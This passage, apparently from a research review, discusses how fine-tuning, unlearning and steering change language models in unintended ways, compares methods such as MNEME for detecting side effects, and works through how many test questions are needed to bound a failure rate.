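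*Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) shows that forgetting also depends on the other tasks in the sequence. With two tasks, greater similarity reduces forgetting, but in one sequence of four tasks, making the first two less similar reduces it. In the experiments of *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting rose without a peak as the last task shared fewer classes with the first. A developer who knows only that two tasks are dissimilar cannot tell from this work whether to expect more or less forgetting.

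### Transfer between language tasks

In language models, the labels and format of the training data can matter more than its subject. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B on datasets of maths, code, customer reviews, toxic text and pairs of sentences, then tested each copy on all of these. Training on code raised accuracy on school maths problems by 9.4 percentage points, while training on arithmetic raised it by 3.6. The code answers were closer in length to the school maths answers than the arithmetic answers were, which may have helped.

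Training on Amazon product reviews lowered accuracy on product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, from 63.6% to 40.0%. Training on film reviews raised it to 85.6%. The Amazon data used ratings of one to five stars, whereas the film and Flipkart data used labels such as positive and negative, so the labels may explain much of the difference in accuracy. Elsewhere, the paper gives a much lower figure, 15.9%, for the same Amazon comparison, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

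Krishna and colleagues then changed the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data from about 20% to 50%. The model trained on the changed data scored 57.8% on film reviews instead of 77.2%, although the subject of the data was the same. Deliberately giving the Amazon reviews wrong labels hardly changed the results on other tasks.

Similarity of meaning, measured with text embeddings, did not consistently track the gains in school maths. Four underlying patterns explained about 75% of the variation in scores across the tests. This is less striking than Jin and Ren's result because, with only ten tests, four patterns would explain at least 40% even if scores on different tests were unrelated. The original model solved only 9.8% of the maths problems, so some of the gains may have come from learning to give complete answers.

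*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023), a master's thesis, found no significant effect of task similarity on forgetting. A program learned a route across a map, trained on an altered map, and then returned to the first. The result is weak evidence about neural networks because the program stored what it learned in a lookup table. The thesis also measured forgetting as the absolute change in route length, so even a shorter route counted as forgetting.

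### Why the results on distance disagree

In the unlearning experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, damage usually decreased with distance in meaning. The experiments that found correlations near zero or a peak at intermediate similarity measured different things, so the results may not conflict.

| Work | Change to the model | Measure of distance | Unit of analysis | Range covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
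| Rinberg and colleagues | Unlearning hazardous biology | Rank by text embedding | Average over many topics | Near neighbours to unrelated topics |
| Jin and Ren | Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks | Words, activations and gradients | Single documents | Mostly unrelated documents |
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Training on a second image task | Share of new images and labels in the blend | Accuracy on the whole first task | Identical to very different tasks |
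| Krishna and colleagues | Fine-tuning on one dataset | Text embeddings | Accuracy on whole datasets | Same subject to different subjects |

The type of intervention matters because unlearning deliberately makes the model's answers about the target wrong. This resembles the last column of the one-example table, where the new output conflicts with the first and damage grows with similarity. Knowledge editing also requires a new answer to an old input. Ordinary training on two very similar tasks usually requires compatible answers, so learning the second task can preserve the first. If this explanation is right, the ripple curve and the intermediate peak can both hold, although nobody has tested both in the same language model.

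The correlation also depends on the range of distances sampled. Suppose that 1% of task-document pairs are close in meaning, and that forgetting is one standard deviation higher in those pairs than in the rest. That is a substantial effect for those pairs, but the correlation across all pairs would be only 0.1. Most documents in a large sample of web text have little to do with any given fine-tuning task, so Jin and Ren's result does not rule out greater damage to the few that are close. A single task, such as paraphrasing, can also cover many subjects, which makes its distance from a document hard to define.

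Averaging can make a weak correlation look strong. If distance has a correlation of 0.1 with damage to single questions, sorting the questions by distance and averaging groups of 400 can raise it to about 0.9, because the unrelated variation mostly cancels. The same applies to the binned scores in the work that predicted misalignment from activations before training. A smooth curve of averages can therefore reflect a real relationship but be nearly useless for predicting whether a particular answer will change.

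There is thus good reason to test subjects because they are close to the target, particularly after unlearning or editing. Among subjects far from the target, distance is little help in choosing which to test.

### Forecasts before the change

Some methods try to forecast side effects before anyone changes the model. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect of steering depended mainly on the behaviour affected, not on the one being steered. This resembles the fragile documents in Jin and Ren's matrix. To forecast whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, Ong and colleagues used ordinary text to learn how activations at one layer carry forward to a later one. They applied this mapping to the steering direction and used simple classifiers to predict the change in each behaviour. The forecast was right for 68 to 78% of the side effects it flagged as important.

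They also tested a common safety check, which measures how similar a steering direction is to the model's direction for refusing requests. That similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals, so low similarity is not evidence that steering is safe.

People are poor at predicting the effects of training data. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 datasets with known side effects, and the researchers predicted the effect correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model got 86%. The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so ordinary data might be easier to judge. But a developer has no list of possible answers and must think of the side effect first.

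*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested an automated forecast on training data with hidden effects. Checks based on keywords and meaning detected no risk, while the new method predicted an increase in the unwanted behaviour. In one case it forecast a rate of 23.2%, but the rate after training was 63.4%. The forecast took between about a tenth and just over a quarter of the computing time needed for training, so it could serve as a quick warning. However, a low forecast would not justify skipping tests after training.

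### Comparing features before and after

Once the changed model exists, a developer can look for differences inside it. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, present a method that does this without the fine-tuning data:

1. Run both models on about 200 million words and word pieces of general text, and record their activations at one layer.
2. Train a sparse network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to describe both sets of activations with one shared dictionary of about 100,000 features.
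3. Measure which features became stronger or weaker.
4. Have a language model describe these features and sort the descriptions into subjects.

The first test of MNEME used three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. MNEME flagged 96% of the exam subjects that had lost accuracy in a small Llama model and 92% in Llama-3-8B. For Zephyr-7B, the MNEME paper's text gives 98% and its chart 88%. When GPT-4o instead guessed from meaning which subjects were related to the unlearned material, it found only 41 to 47% of the damaged ones. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 25.7% on professional medicine, as one might expect, but also from 49.0% to 41.9% on professional law.

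Kassem and colleagues call these percentages accuracy, but their formula leaves out false alarms, so a method that flagged every subject would score 100%. The list of damaged subjects may also include changes due to chance, such as a fall from 51% to 48% in college computer science.

The results for other kinds of training were less consistent. For a Qwen model trained on insecure code, the paper gives a detection rate of 50% in its introduction and 68.2% in its results. The paper also reports false alarms for exam subjects, where 91.5% of MNEME's warnings about that model were correct, but it found only 63% of the damaged subjects. When the training used ordinary instructions, MNEME found 92.9% of the harmful changes, slightly fewer than the 94.1% GPT-4o found by guessing. MNEME is useful for choosing what to test, but it needs access to both models' activations and cannot prove that a changed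 feature caused a changed behaviour.

Comparing the models' answers can also reveal changes that don't show up in scores. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a search that proposes descriptions of how two models differ and then checks them. In one comparison, scores on 135 categories of questions about personality and values changed by an average of 0.015. The search still found systematic differences in the answers, and how much a category's score changed was almost unrelated to how easily the two models' answers could be told apart.

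### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a changed model fails on a fraction p of the questions it will receive, and a developer tests n of them, chosen independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 300 gives p = 0.99%. If all 300 answers are good, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The table shows how often a test would find no failures at different failure rates.

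| True failure rate | 100 questions | 300 questions | 1,000 questions | 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% | 0.7% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

A failure rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 bad answers per million, but a test of 300 questions would miss it about 22% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 598 questions.

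These figures apply only to the kind of questions in the sample. If one question in 10,000 is about a particular subject and the model can no longer answer any of them, a random sample of 300 questions has a 97% chance of missing the problem. The calculation is also valid only if the questions are independent, so 300 rewordings of one question give far less assurance than 300 different ones.

Scoring errors weaken the result further. In the comparison with human raters described earlier, a judge model caught 85% of the answers that people called misaligned. At that detection rate, 300 clean results would only show that the failure rate is below about 1.2%.

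Developers often test several versions and release the one with the best results, which also invalidates the calculation. If ten versions each fail on 1% of questions, and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes all 300. The developer would then need new questions to test the chosen version.

### What a reasonable test set contains

The evidence favours testing on both a random sample of real use and questions aimed at likely damage. The random sample gives an estimate of the overall failure rate, and its size should depend on what failure rate would be unacceptable. The targeted questions should be scored separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort that estimate.

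Some of the targeted questions should cover the target's close neighbours, including other facts about an edited subject. Others should share wording, answer format or a necessary operation with the training data, even if their subjects are distant. A developer who keeps the results of earlier changes can add the questions whose answers were easily disrupted. If a tool such as MNEME flags an unexpected subject, the questions should cover it too.

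The set needs to cover behaviour as well as knowledge. When Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-7B-Instruct on four more tasks, its average score for following instructions fell from 39.9 to 21.0, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam, fell only from 18.2 to 17.2. Open-ended questions about honesty, refusals and people in danger could reveal changes that neither test measures. Some of these questions should use the format of the fine-tuning data, because misalignment may appear only in that format.

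A developer can cover many subjects by dividing the questions into groups, one per subject. Ten questions per subject are enough to detect a collapse, since a model that fails half the time on a subject has only a 0.1% chance of answering all ten correctly. Ten correct answers don't rule out moderate damage, because they are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The developer should test the original model on the same questions to separate new failures from old ones. Even then, a small difference between the models could be due to chance. If 12 of 300 answers change from right to wrong and six change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by two percentage points. But a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely.
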